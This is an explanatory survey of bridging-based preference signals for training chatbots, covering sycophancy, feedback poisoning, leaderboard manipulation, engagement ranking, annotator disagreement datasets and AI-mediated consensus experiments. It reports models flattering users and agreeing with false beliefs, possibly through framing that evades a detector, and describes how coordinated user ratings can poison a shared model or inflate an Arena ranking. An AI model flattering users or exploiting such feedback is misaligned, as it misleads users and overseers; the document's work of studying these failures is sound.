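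This bias favours whatever the user seems to believe, so it can favour agreement both with a prompt claiming that immigration ruins wages and with one claiming that it never affects them. Shapira and colleagues point out that a reward model can therefore learn to reward agreement even from data that cover both sides of an issue. Adding more conservatives or more liberals to the pool of raters would not necessarily help.

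The paper suggests two reasons why raters might favour answers that agree with the user. A rater may prefer the kinder or more supportive answer without sharing the user's mistaken belief, or may share the belief and reward the answer that confirms it. If the second reason is important, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, as with thumbs-up buttons. The paper presents this as a conjecture and doesn't test it.

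The paper tests how often reward models favor responses that agree with a user's mistake. For each factual question in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a previous one, the researchers generated 64 responses that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As they increased the number of answers, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward models favored agreement and fell on the others.

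Preference training doesn't always produce flattery, and on most of these prompts the reward models favoured the correction. But these questions had known answers, and it is harder to say when agreeing with the user is a fault on political questions, which often have none.

Shapira and colleagues also derive a remedy that subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. In the example with k at 3, a penalty of about 0.29 would keep agreement at its original 30%. They prove that the right penalty prevents any increase in agreement while changing the trained model as little as possible. But the remedy requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and a model might learn to agree in ways the detector misses, such as through selective framing.

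### How few votes it takes to steer a shared model

The GPT-4o users were presumably giving sincere ratings. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied what a dishonest user could do with only a normal account. Such a user can write prompts and rate the answers, but can only rate text that the model itself produced. The researchers simulated a user who got a model to produce a false statement some of the time and rewarded it when it did. They then trained the model on a mix of these ratings and ordinary feedback.

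In the main experiments, 200 of the 2,000 training examples were malicious. When the target was a false claim about an imaginary animal, the model chose it over the correct answer 5% of the time before training and 51% or 65% of the time afterwards, depending on the version of the attack. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%. The models' scores on a general knowledge and reasoning test hardly changed, so a developer who relied on such tests would not have noticed the attack.

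Diluting the malicious feedback helped less than one might expect. With 100 malicious examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial claim 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of malicious examples matters more than their share. They suspect this is because the malicious examples all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary feedback is about other things and does little to counteract them. If this holds for larger systems, millions of honest users would offer less protection than they seem to.

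These results come mostly from forced choices between two answers. When the researchers asked open questions about the imaginary animal or the financial news, the model usually answered as it had before the attack. Even in a preliminary run where half of the 10,000 examples were malicious, it gave the false answer only 16% of the time. The attack worked better on computer code, where the model used an insecure setting in 60% of its open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to teach it a new fact. The attack was also much weaker with a second training method, at about 11% in forced choices and 5% in open answers.

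The tests used open models with about 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Commercial developers may also filter feedback in ways that outsiders can't see. A single user would have to submit hundreds of ratings to match the main experiments, so a simple limit on ratings per account would make the attack harder. The study shows that a small amount of coordinated feedback can change a model for everyone, but not that anyone has done this to a commercial chatbot.

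Votes on public leaderboards have a similar weakness. Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models, asks visitors which of two unnamed models gave the better answer. It then fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes, which gives a score to each AI model instead of each answer. Developers use such rankings to advertise their models, and researchers have used data from the site to train reward models. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) used 55,000 published votes on 64 models to study how bad votes could affect the rankings.

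Researchers simulated a developer trying to promote each of three models. When 10% of the votes were adversarial, one model rose from 21st to 17th, another from 36th to 29th and the third from 39th to 28th. Voters don't see the models' names until after they vote, but a developer can often recognise its own model's writing. A fairly simple detector correctly identified over 90% of the texts written by each of the three models.

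Zhao and colleagues also simulated voters who didn't care by replacing 10% of the votes with random ones. Two of the three models moved five places, one up and one down. Some of the movement in the adversarial test may therefore have occurred because models in the middle of the ranking have similar scores. With 1% adversarial votes, one of the models those votes were meant to promote even fell two places.

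The researchers simulated a site with minimal quality control, while the real site had bot checks, daily limits and a test for unusual voters. To test the bot checks, they ran 100 automated queries on the live site in October 2024 and successfully submitted votes, choosing only ties to avoid distorting the data. They did not test whether the site would have caught and removed a real campaign afterwards. Removing everyone who disagrees with the majority isn't a good solution, because careful people also disagree about open-ended answers, and an attacker can hide among them.

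### What engagement ranking promotes

Social networks have used engagement to choose content for far longer than today's chatbots have existed, so there is more evidence on its effects. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) examined Twitter's ranking algorithm in February 2023. The researchers recruited 806 users in the United States and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen for each user and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without seeing which list each came from.

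The algorithm's choices were more partisan than the tweets in the chronological list and expressed more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations in each case. Among political tweets, the algorithm's choices expressed more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. Participants also felt worse about the other side after reading the algorithm's selection. They valued its political tweets less than those in the chronological list, by 0.18 standard deviations, even though Twitter's own tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site.

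Milli and colleagues reranked roughly twenty tweets for each Twitter user in their study, according to which ones that person had said they wanted to see. The resulting list was less angry and less partisan. But nearly all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. The researchers did better when they broke ties between equally rated tweets in favour of those that weren't hostile to the reader's opponents. This reduced the hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side.

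Only the person who would read each list judged it, so people on the other side had no say over attacks on them. A chatbot that learns from each user's private ratings has the same problem. A bridging signal would have given the other side a say, but the study did not test one. Its sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and it measured immediate reactions, not lasting changes in attitude.

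*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) found a similar pattern on X when it compared the algorithmic For You feed with the chronological Following feed. The algorithm increased toxic content by 39.2% and polarizing content by 32.3%. Toxic content increased by 80.3% for left-leaning users but did not change significantly for right-leaning users, so an average across all users can hide large differences between political groups.

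Such audits record what an algorithm shows people at a given time, but rankings and behaviour also influence each other. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) studied this feedback loop in controlled experiments. The combination of rewarding engagement and personalising rankings made audiences more polarised and led them to consume more ideologically extreme content.

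The closest thing to a field test of steering by cross-partisan agreement is one arm of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, by Stray and colleagues, which selected posts using predicted approval from both parties. The arm included 1,433 people and did not significantly reduce polarization on its own. GPT-4o-mini, a language model, scored each candidate post from 1 to 5 for predicted approval by each party. A post needed at least a 3 from both, and posts were more likely to appear if the lower of their two scores was higher. This applies the worst-group rule to predicted ratings.

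This arm was also the only one of the five that appeared to reduce time spent on X. These results do not clearly show that bridging failed, though. The trial's effects were all small, at about 0.04 standard deviations even in the two arms that reached significance, and a single arm had limited power to detect them. It started on X and Reddit only a month before the election and on Facebook two weeks later. Most importantly, no Republicans or Democrats rated the posts, and the team did not systematically check the language model's guesses about what they would like. The trial therefore tested one rough approximation of bridging, and gives no strong reason to expect a signal based on real ratings to succeed or fail.

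### Which of these faults bridging can fix

These cases show two faults in raw user feedback. In the GPT-4o case, users rewarded answers that pleased them personally, which didn't require one group to outnumber another. In the poisoning and leaderboard studies, a few people added enough votes to change a result that everyone shares. Engagement ranking has some of both faults, because it caters to what holds each person's attention and gives very active users more influence.

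Bridging mainly protects against outvoting and flooding because, as the earlier examples showed, extra votes from one camp do little to raise a bridging score. It could also help against the attack in *LLM Hypnosis*, where one person wrote the prompts and rated the answers. A rule that requires approval from several raters with different histories would ignore that person's ratings until others had judged the same text. But much of this protection comes from requiring several independent raters, which a developer could do without considering their politics. An attacker with many accounts could still try to imitate different camps, as a later section discusses.

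On Chatbot Arena, the relevant camps would be non-political groups, such as people who always vote for one company's model. Voting records might reveal such a group, and a bridging algorithm could then discount its support. But the site would need reliable voting histories, and Zhao and colleagues note that it identifies voters by their internet address, which a determined attacker can change.

Flattery is harder to fix this way because people in the other camp never see the answers a user gets in private. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) point out in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* that a model can seem to represent many views across all its users while repeating each user's own view back to them.

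Showing some of these conversations to people from both camps should help when the flattery is political. But the developer would need permission to share them, and the most important conversations may be the hardest to share. After the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI said people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier.

Much of the GPT-4o flattery had no obvious political side. When a model encourages someone to act on an impulse or tells them that their anger is justified, Republicans and Democrats may well react alike. Suppose 60% of the raters in each camp prefer a supportive answer to an honest one. A bridging rule that scores answers by their support in the less favourable camp then gives the supportive answer 60%, the same as a simple vote. If outside raters do reject the flattery, the improvement comes from asking someone other than the user, and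 raters from a single camp might do just as well. For this kind of sycophancy, it makes more sense to have different people write the prompts and rate the answers, and to penalise agreement with false beliefs.

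## What annotation data show about disagreement between raters

Most of the data that developers use to train models don't link ratings to the people who gave them or include ratings of the same answers by people from different camps, and a bridging signal needs both.

### How developers collect preference data

Usually only one annotator judges each pair of answers, and a single judgement can't show whether anyone else would have disagreed. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) consider it too expensive to collect more judgements for existing datasets.

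Some projects pay several people to judge each pair of answers but publish only a combined label. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. Both originally came out without the individual judgements, and HelpSteer2 also left out examples with high disagreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual judgements with help from the datasets' creators and published them.

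Few public datasets have several annotations per comparison. The experiments in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) use four, but one of them, PersonalLLM, has scores from ten reward models instead of human ratings (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, *LoRe*, 2025).

### Why annotators disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues counted a pair of answers as contested if annotators preferred different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were contested. Annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

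The researchers then read samples of the contested pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten categories, none of which is political disagreement. Many pairs had more than one cause. Length was the most common, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Formatting contributed to 20% and 32% of disagreements, and ambiguous prompts to 20% and 22%. Factual errors and similar faults, which some annotators may have missed, contributed to 14% and 24%. In MultiPref, annotators also disagreed about how a model should refuse a request.

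This is a problem for bridging because matrix factorization finds whatever axis explains the most disagreement. With these data, that axis could easily be a preference for long or short answers. The score would then favour answers that both kinds of reader like, which may be useful but has nothing to do with politics. Community Notes gets a political axis because its raters judge notes on contested public claims. A developer who wants a political axis probably has to collect ratings on political prompts.

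Some disagreement comes from raters judging inconsistently rather than from differences between camps. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in only 68% of 75 comparisons. Suppose everyone has a settled preference but reports it correctly only 80% of the time. A person's two choices would then match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and so would the choices of two people with identical tastes. That is within the 63–77% range of agreement that Casper and colleagues found in RLHF projects. The sample is tiny and the task was unusual, since the answers differed in how they used a chatbot's memory of the user. Still, the result shows that a split vote is weak evidence that raters have different preferences.

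*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some annotations reflect no preference because the annotator had none before being asked. Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from differences in taste rather than mistakes. They found a sensible reason for each side's choice, but this doesn't establish that the same annotators would choose the same way again. Separating taste from noise requires following the same people across many items.

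### What reward models learn from contested pairs

Zhang, Wang and colleagues also trained reward models on the two datasets and tested them on 500 held-out examples from each. One model was trained on the annotators' combined labels to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores, which run from 1 to 5. On average, it scored the two answers in a pair 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed, 1.22 points apart when they didn't, and 1.34 points apart when they strongly disagreed. A model trained on such scores will learn to favor one side's preferred answer almost as strongly as if everyone had preferred it.

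A small gap between a reward model's scores for two responses was no better than guessing at identifying pairs that raters strongly contested. On a measure where 1 means perfect detection and 0.5 means guessing, standard Bradley-Terry reward models scored 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2. Training on every individual judgement instead of the majority label didn't help.

Reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer did better, at 0.62 and 0.58, and were just as accurate at predicting which answer annotators preferred. Developers could use them to flag controversial answers, but the predicted scores don't show whether the dissenters come from one camp or both. A cheaper method from Padmakumar and colleagues has the same limit. They had a language model produce ten simulated judgements for each pair of answers and used the split to estimate how contested the pair was.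 On prompts with several acceptable answers, this method raised the correlation between the reward model's predictions and people's estimates of public preference from 0.57 to 0.63.

Pooled training also leaves it unclear whose opinions the reward reflects. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) had seven open-source reward models score the possible answers to 493 questions from US opinion surveys, then converted the scores into percentages and compared them with the responses of 60 demographic groups. Ranking the groups by how closely each model matched them gave a similar order across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 overall and 0.83 for political parties. The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education, while people with more extreme political views were among the worst matched. Adding a description of a group to the prompt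 did not reliably move a model towards that group's opinions.

These rankings can mislead, because a reward model that gives all the options similar scores will appear to match any group whose members are evenly split, even if it has learned nothing about that group. The agreement between models is more informative, because it suggests that switching to another reward model wouldn't remove the bias.

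### How annotators' politics change the trained model

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, AAAI 2026) provides the most direct evidence on political disagreement. Its 1,095 participants, from the United States and Germany, each rated five answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities, giving 27,375 ratings. Conservatives rated the answers 27% higher than liberals did for emotional awareness and 27.9% higher for sensitivity, but ratings of toxicity, helpfulness and stereotypical bias did not differ significantly by politics. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. These percentages come from a regression on a five-point scale, so they probably describe differences in odds rather than points.

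People with the same politics also disagreed with each other a lot. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement on toxicity ratings was 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives. A party label therefore predicts only a small part of how somebody will judge an answer.

The researchers then fine-tuned seven small models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on ratings from different groups. The choice of raters had a modest effect. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings.

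The method of handling disagreement had a larger effect. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on the study's scale, compared with 0.229 for average ratings, 0.158 for majority labels, and 0.039 for unanimous ratings only. The last result is weak evidence against rewarding agreement, because people gave differing ratings to about 85% of the answers, so the unanimity rule would have left only around 260 of the 1,761 answers to learn from. Comparing averages with majority labels is fairer, since both give one label per answer, and it suggests that majority labels discard useful information. These results count against rewarding agreement by deleting every answer people disagree about, but a bridging score doesn't require unanimity and can use every rating.

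### Datasets that identify the raters

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) built *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* to connect ratings with the people who gave them. It covers 1,500 participants born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and scored the answers from 1 to 100. An anonymous ID links every score to a profile with the person's age, religion, education and other characteristics, plus a short description of their values in their own words. The standard questions did not cover political party.

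PRISM shows that which model people prefer depends on who is asked. US participants offered the most popular model alongside three others chosen at random had only a 45% chance of picking it. In another test, random samples of 100 people chose a single model for everyone. Samples of white participants chose models that did slightly better for the US population on average than those chosen by representative samples, but worse for people who weren't white.

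PRISM's weakness for bridging is that participants wrote their own prompts. Each person scored about 46 answers, a reasonable history, but two people rarely scored the same one. The researchers found some clusters of near-identical prompts, such as one asking whether God exists, with seven religious and seven non-religious participants. But these overlaps are accidental, and the answers participants scored could still differ.

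In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States rate the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. Most annotation tasks use three to five raters per conversation. A second set has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 raters each. Because every rater in the first set rated all 350 conversations, one could run a factor model on it to look for groups of raters with similar views. But only about 14% of the 350 conversations, or roughly 50, were on political topics, and the dataset records raters' age, gender and race but not their party. It is better suited to testing a bridging formula than to training a reward model.

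The DICES data also show that ordinary raters can widely agree with each other and still disagree with experts. Safety specialists disagreed with the majority of ordinary raters on 34% of the conversations. In nearly all of these cases, the specialists judged the conversation unsafe and the majority judged it safe.

Even with enough raters, a dataset can hide disagreement if the answers they compare are too similar. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared their choices with the output of 21 language models. People varied widely in whether they preferred traditional or secular values, and whether they emphasized security or self-expression. The models' English answers nearly all fell on the secular and self-expressive side. When a model wrote four answers to a prompt, on average only 15% of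 the sets included a traditional one. A religious annotator and a secular one who see four secular answers may well pick the same one, which the data will record as agreement.

Asking a model to write four answers that "represent diverse values" raised that figure to 60%. The researchers used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons that includes 2,582 prompts with at least ten annotators each. This dataset comes closest to what a bridging reward for chatbots would need, because different people judged the same deliberately varied answers.

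### Reward models that learn from similar raters

Several research groups have built reward models that work much like the Community Notes algorithm. The models compare people by their past choices and predict a person's missing choices from those of similar people. The groups use these predictions to personalise answers, not to find agreement across camps.

*CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) represents people and answers as points in a network, linked by approval or disapproval. Information passes along the links, so the model can compare two people who never rated the same answer if a third person's ratings connect them. The method was tested on 10,000 simulated users in two groups, one that cared most about helpfulness and one that cared most about honesty. A standard reward model was right about 74.5% of the pairs on which the groups agreed and 49.9% of those on which they differed,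 no better than chance. With eight judgements per user, CoPL performed nearly as well as a model given everyone's group from the start. Real people would be harder to place, because simulated users follow their group's rule without moods or mistakes.

LoRe, the method of Bose and colleagues, learns a small number of shared scoring functions and gives each person a set of weights for combining them:

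reward for person i = w_i1 × R_1 + w_i2 × R_2 + … + w_iB × R_B

It predicted new users' choices on PRISM correctly 71% of the time with about four examples per person, compared with 61% for a single pooled model. The gain was smaller on a set of Reddit post summaries, where accuracy averaged 66.5% across 40 annotators, compared with 63.7%.

The same predictions can be used to personalise answers or to find common ground. In the immigration example, suppose R_1 measures how well an answer suits people who want less immigration, and R_2 how well it suits people who want more. The partisan answer gets 0.9 and 0.1, and the common-ground answer gets 0.6 on both. A person with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would score the partisan answer 0.82 and the common-ground answer 0.60, while a person with the opposite weights would score them 0.18 and 0.60. A personalised chatbot would show the first person the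 partisan answer and look for a different one for the second. A bridging reward that takes the lower of R_1 and R_2 would choose the common-ground answer for both people.

Unlike the Community Notes model, LoRe has no separate term for shared support, so the developer has to add this last step. Comparisons show which of two answers a person prefers, but not whether the person approves of either, so both camps could prefer an answer that neither finds acceptable. PRISM's 1-to-100 scores avoid this problem, although people may use the scale differently.

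Decomposed reward models, which Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, need even less data. The method represents each answer as a list of numbers, subtracts the rejected answer's numbers from the preferred answer's, and finds the main directions in these differences. The directions correspond to qualities such as helpfulness, safety and humour. The method works on ordinary comparisons without rater IDs, so it can't show which people care about which quality. A developer could use it to find qualities that people may disagree about, but would need identified raters to learn whether those disagreements divide people into groups.

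*Hidden Consensus* (2026) objects that a method can take account of diverse opinions and still reduce several acceptable answers to one. This objection applies to bridging as well as to pooled rewards. If religious and secular users want different kinds of comfort after a death, a compromise may suit neither group, and a personalised answer may be better. The case for bridging is stronger where everyone has a stake in the same answer, as with a public note or a chatbot's default response to a political question.

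### How much data a bridging signal needs

Raters don't all have to rate the same answers, as long as a chain of shared answers connects raters on the left with raters on the right. If people on the left rate only one set of answers and people on the right only another, no calculation can reliably place the two groups on a common scale.

Each rater also needs a history of judgements. Eight per rater were enough in CoPL's simulation. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) refitted the Community Notes model to X's public data and kept the original system's minimum of ten ratings per person. Even a long history of judgements about recipes and computer code would probably reveal little about a person's politics.

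The number of ratings per item matters most when the score depends on the less favourable camp. If 60% of each camp would approve of an answer and five raters are sampled from each, the lower of the two sample approval rates averages 48%, because in most samples at least one rate falls below 60% by chance. With 18 raters from each camp, the average is about 53%. A reward model can smooth out some of this noise by learning from many similar answers, so a developer could train it on items with few ratings and save those with many for testing.

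| Data | Raters per item | Items per rater | Politics recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Usually 1 | About 46 answers | No |
| DICES, smaller set | 123 | 350 conversations | No |
| Ali and colleagues | About 3 | 5 answers | Yes |
| Community Notes | About 91 on average | About 199 notes on average | No |

The Community Notes averages come from the 212.9 million ratings that Andreou and Sirivianos analysed. No chatbot dataset in the table combines many raters per item, long rating histories and a record of raters' politics.

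### Inferred viewpoints and declared labels

The simplest way to learn raters' politics is to ask them. In the study described in *Remove, Reduce, Inform* (2022), 18 liberals, 18 conservatives and 18 others rated each of 368 possibly misleading articles. The third group included centrists and people whose party didn't match their ideology, which shows that a single label can miss part of a person's politics. Conservatives were harder to find among the paid online workers, so the median conservative rated 17 articles and the median liberal 11.

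*Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (2021) reports the correlation between the average ratings that self-declared liberals and conservatives gave the same items. When raters did no research, it was 0.90 for non-political items and 0.69 for political ones. The correlation for political items rose to about 0.8 both when raters searched for evidence and when they reviewed it. Some of the partisan gap therefore came from missing information, and a developer might get more agreement by giving raters sources than by changing the formula that combines their ratings.

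Researchers can also sort people by the positions that Community Notes infers from their ratings. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) classifies raters below −0.15 as left, those above 0.15 as right and the rest as neutral. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) instead checks whether a person's ratings consistently defend one party's politicians and attack the other's. It describes the result as a proxy for political bias in behaviour, not a measure of the person's beliefs.

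People's ratings can reveal divisions that party labels miss. Andreou and Sirivianos found two axes in the Community Notes data, one for left and right and a largely independent one that they interpret as trust in institutions. Adding the second axis improved predictions of ratings that weren't used to fit the model, while a third added little. Two conservatives may disagree sharply about a note that cites a public health agency, even though a party label would group them together. X's model has only one axis, so it doesn't capture this division either.

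Inferred positions have a less obvious weakness, which *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?* (2026) sets out mathematically. Ratings alone don't determine where the neutral point lies. If one adds a constant c to every rater's position and subtracts c × f_n from every note's score, all the predicted ratings stay the same:

(i_n − c × f_n) + (f_u + c) × f_n = i_n + f_u × f_n

Suppose one note has a score of 0.5 and a factor of −0.4, and another has a score of 0.4 and a factor of +0.4. Shifting every rater by −0.25 changes the scores to 0.4 and 0.5, which reverses the notes' order even though no rating has changed. The paper proves that for any two notes with different leanings, some shift reverses their order.

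In practice, regularization sets zero at the raters' average position, which is a fair midpoint only if the camps are balanced. With 700 people in one camp and 300 in the other, zero would be closer to the larger camp. If everyone rated both immigration answers, the partisan answer would score 66% and the common-ground answer 60%, before subtracting the general level of leniency, exactly as in a simple vote. The earlier examples, in which extra votes from one camp had little effect, assumed that the neutral point stayed halfway between the camps.

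A developer could supplement the ratings by asking a sample of raters about their politics, checking that the inferred axis separates the two political groups, and putting zero midway between the groups' average positions. The partisan answer's score would then fall to 50%, and the common-ground answer would win with 60%.

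## Experiments that train models to win agreement

In 2022, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained a language model to write statements that small groups of people with different opinions on a question could endorse. Everyone in a group rated the same texts, and the researchers knew each person's opinion on the question, so they avoided the main gap in ordinary preference data.

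### Writing for a small group

For *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues recruited 3,211 people in the UK and put them in 746 groups. Each person wrote a short opinion on a question such as "should we raise taxes on the rich?" Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, generated candidate statements from each group's opinions. The group's members then rated each statement from 1 to 7 on its quality and on how much they agreed with it.

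The researchers fine-tuned Chinchilla on the statements that people rated highly for quality. They ignored the agreement ratings at this step so that the model would keep producing a range of positions. They used those ratings to train a separate reward model, which reads one person's opinion and a statement and predicts how much that person would agree. To answer a new question, the system writes 16 statements, predicts how much each group member would agree with each one, and shows the statement with the highest combined score. A single setting controls how the predictions are combined, ranging from the average through the product to the minimum.

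The reward therefore only chose among 16 finished statements, each of which the model was already fairly likely to write. Reinforcement learning applies stronger pressure and can push a model towards text it would almost never have written. Li and colleagues expect trouble for RLCF under that pressure, but the experiment provides little evidence about whether that happens.

The main version of the system used the average. Its statements won more than 70% of comparisons with those of the original Chinchilla model, which had only a prompt. Most of that improvement seems to have come from fine-tuning on quality. In a regression on the agreement ratings, fine-tuning had an effect of 0.40, and choosing the final statement by predicted agreement added 0.12. Participants also preferred the system's best statement to the best opinion written by another group member 65% of the time, although people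 had written those opinions to state their own views, not to find a compromise. Groups were split on about half of the questions. In 41% of those cases, at least one of the system's statements won some agreement from every member.

To check whether the model had simply learned to write pleasant generalities, the researchers secretly left one or two of five people's opinions out of the prompt. Those people agreed with the resulting statement 0.47 points less than the others did on the 7-point scale, but rated its quality about the same. The model was therefore responding to the particular opinions it had read. This is useful for mediation, but less so for a chatbot that has to write one default answer for millions of people whose opinions it has never seen.

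Bakker and colleagues also compared different ways of combining the predictions. Choosing by the average, the product or the minimum made no reliable difference to the average rating or to the rating of the least satisfied member. The choice of rule can still matter, depending on the candidates. If all 16 are compromises, much the same statement will win under any rule. The rules disagreed in the immigration example because one option was a partisan answer that most people liked.

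*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) gives the worst-off member more influence by applying the rule as each piece of the statement is written, instead of to finished drafts. The least satisfied member fared better than under simpler methods, but the experiments used language models in place of human members.

### The Habermas Machine

DeepMind's next version is named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who proposed that rational people reach agreement when they deliberate under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in the UK, usually in groups of five. As before, participants wrote their opinions in private and a model drafted statements. The reward model then predicted how each person would rank the drafts, and the system ran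 a simulated election with the predicted rankings. Participants ranked the drafts the system returned and wrote criticisms of the winner, which the system used to write a revised set.

A follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), gives the Schulze method as an example of the voting rule. This method avoids the problem with Borda counts described earlier, because near-copies of a statement can't change the winner. But like Copeland's rule, it always chooses the statement that beats every other one by majority, if there is one, so it would pick the partisan immigration answer. The Habermas Machine is therefore good evidence that a model can write for people who disagree, but only indirect evidence for a bridging reward.

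To compare the system with people, the researchers made one member of each of 75 six-person groups a mediator. These mediators weren't professionals, but they received some training and a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human mediator's 44%. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority view.

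The researchers measured agreement on a question by subtracting the minority's percentage of a group from the majority's, so a group split four to one scores 60 and a unanimous group scores 100. After deliberation, the score rose by about eight points on average. In the first of three sets of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. In a control experiment, 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and their agreement scores didn't change. The increase may come from mediation in general rather than from the AI, though, because people converged by a similar amount when they preferred the human mediator's statement.

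Some of this convergence was movement towards the larger side. When a group disagreed at the start, the majority grew in 29–32% of rounds and the minority in 20–26%. Tessler and colleagues also measured how far the statements leaned each way by placing every opinion and statement on a line between the two sides. A statement exactly halfway between them would give the minority a weight of 0.5. In the first statements, the minority had a weight of 0.29, which matched its average share of the group (29%). After the written criticisms, its weight rose to 0.36.

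Tessler and colleagues repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, who met online for three weekly sessions. Agreement rose by a similar amount. Every group discussed the same nine questions, and on five of them opinion moved in the same direction across groups, though the evidence was marginal for three of the five. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Opinion on Brexit didn't move. The researchers found no sign that a slant in the statements had caused the shifts, but a test on 200 people could miss a small effect that would matter in a system with millions of users.

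Critics have mostly objected to the goal. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* argues that the designers built the system to produce agreement and then treated agreement as proof that it worked. This criticism is fair for the endorsement ratings, which were both the training target and a main result. It is less fair for the drop in division, because the researchers didn't train the system to change anyone's mind. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports the philosopher Alessandro Volpe's argument that Habermas himself never made consensus the aim of deliberation. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández (2025) objects that the design simplifies deliberation and gives people a secondary role in it.

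Cohen and Kugelberg (2025), in *AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes*, point out that participants knew an algorithm had written the statements, and that some may have trusted it as objective because they misunderstood design choices such as the ranking method. If so, they endorsed the statements partly because they thought the source was neutral. An experiment could measure this effect by showing people the same statements labelled as coming from different sources.

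The 2026 follow-up adds the concern that, with many participants, training for endorsement might produce short, bland statements. The paper suggests splitting 1,000 people into groups of ten, finding common ground in each group, and merging the results in stages. This would make each step easier to check, but a view held by one person in every group could disappear in the first round, even though 100 people hold it.

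### Agreeing on principles instead of answers

A developer can also seek agreement once, on the rules a model should follow, and then train the model to follow them. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) did this with Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, in *Collective Constitutional AI*. Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, trains a model to follow a written list of principles, using an AI model to judge which answers fit them better. Anthropic had written its own list, and the researchers asked 1,002 US adults to propose and vote on principles for a second one.

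Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and statements they judged hateful or irrelevant, which left 275. The voting patterns divided people into two groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. Huang and colleagues ranked the statements by group-aware consensus, the product of the two groups' agreement rates. They kept the highest-ranked statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's list. The resulting cut-off score was 0.723.

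This process is only partly majority rule, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes it that way. To reach a product of 0.723, a principle needs at least 72.3% agreement in each group, or about 85% in both if the rates are equal. If everybody in the larger group and 60% of the smaller group supported a principle, it would have about 86% support overall and still fail. This protects the smaller group from being outvoted, but not people who are outnumbered within both groups.

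Compared with a model trained on Anthropic's principles, the publicly guided model showed less social bias, such as stereotypes about groups, on all nine dimensions tested. It did equally well in language, mathematics and tests of helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe them positively where the other model refused. The experiment can't show that cross-group agreement caused these differences, because the two lists of principles differed in who wrote them as well as in how the researchers selected them. A third model, trained on the principles with the most votes overall, would have separated the two explanations. That model might not have differed much from the publicly guided one, since half of all the statements scored at least 0.70 for consensus.

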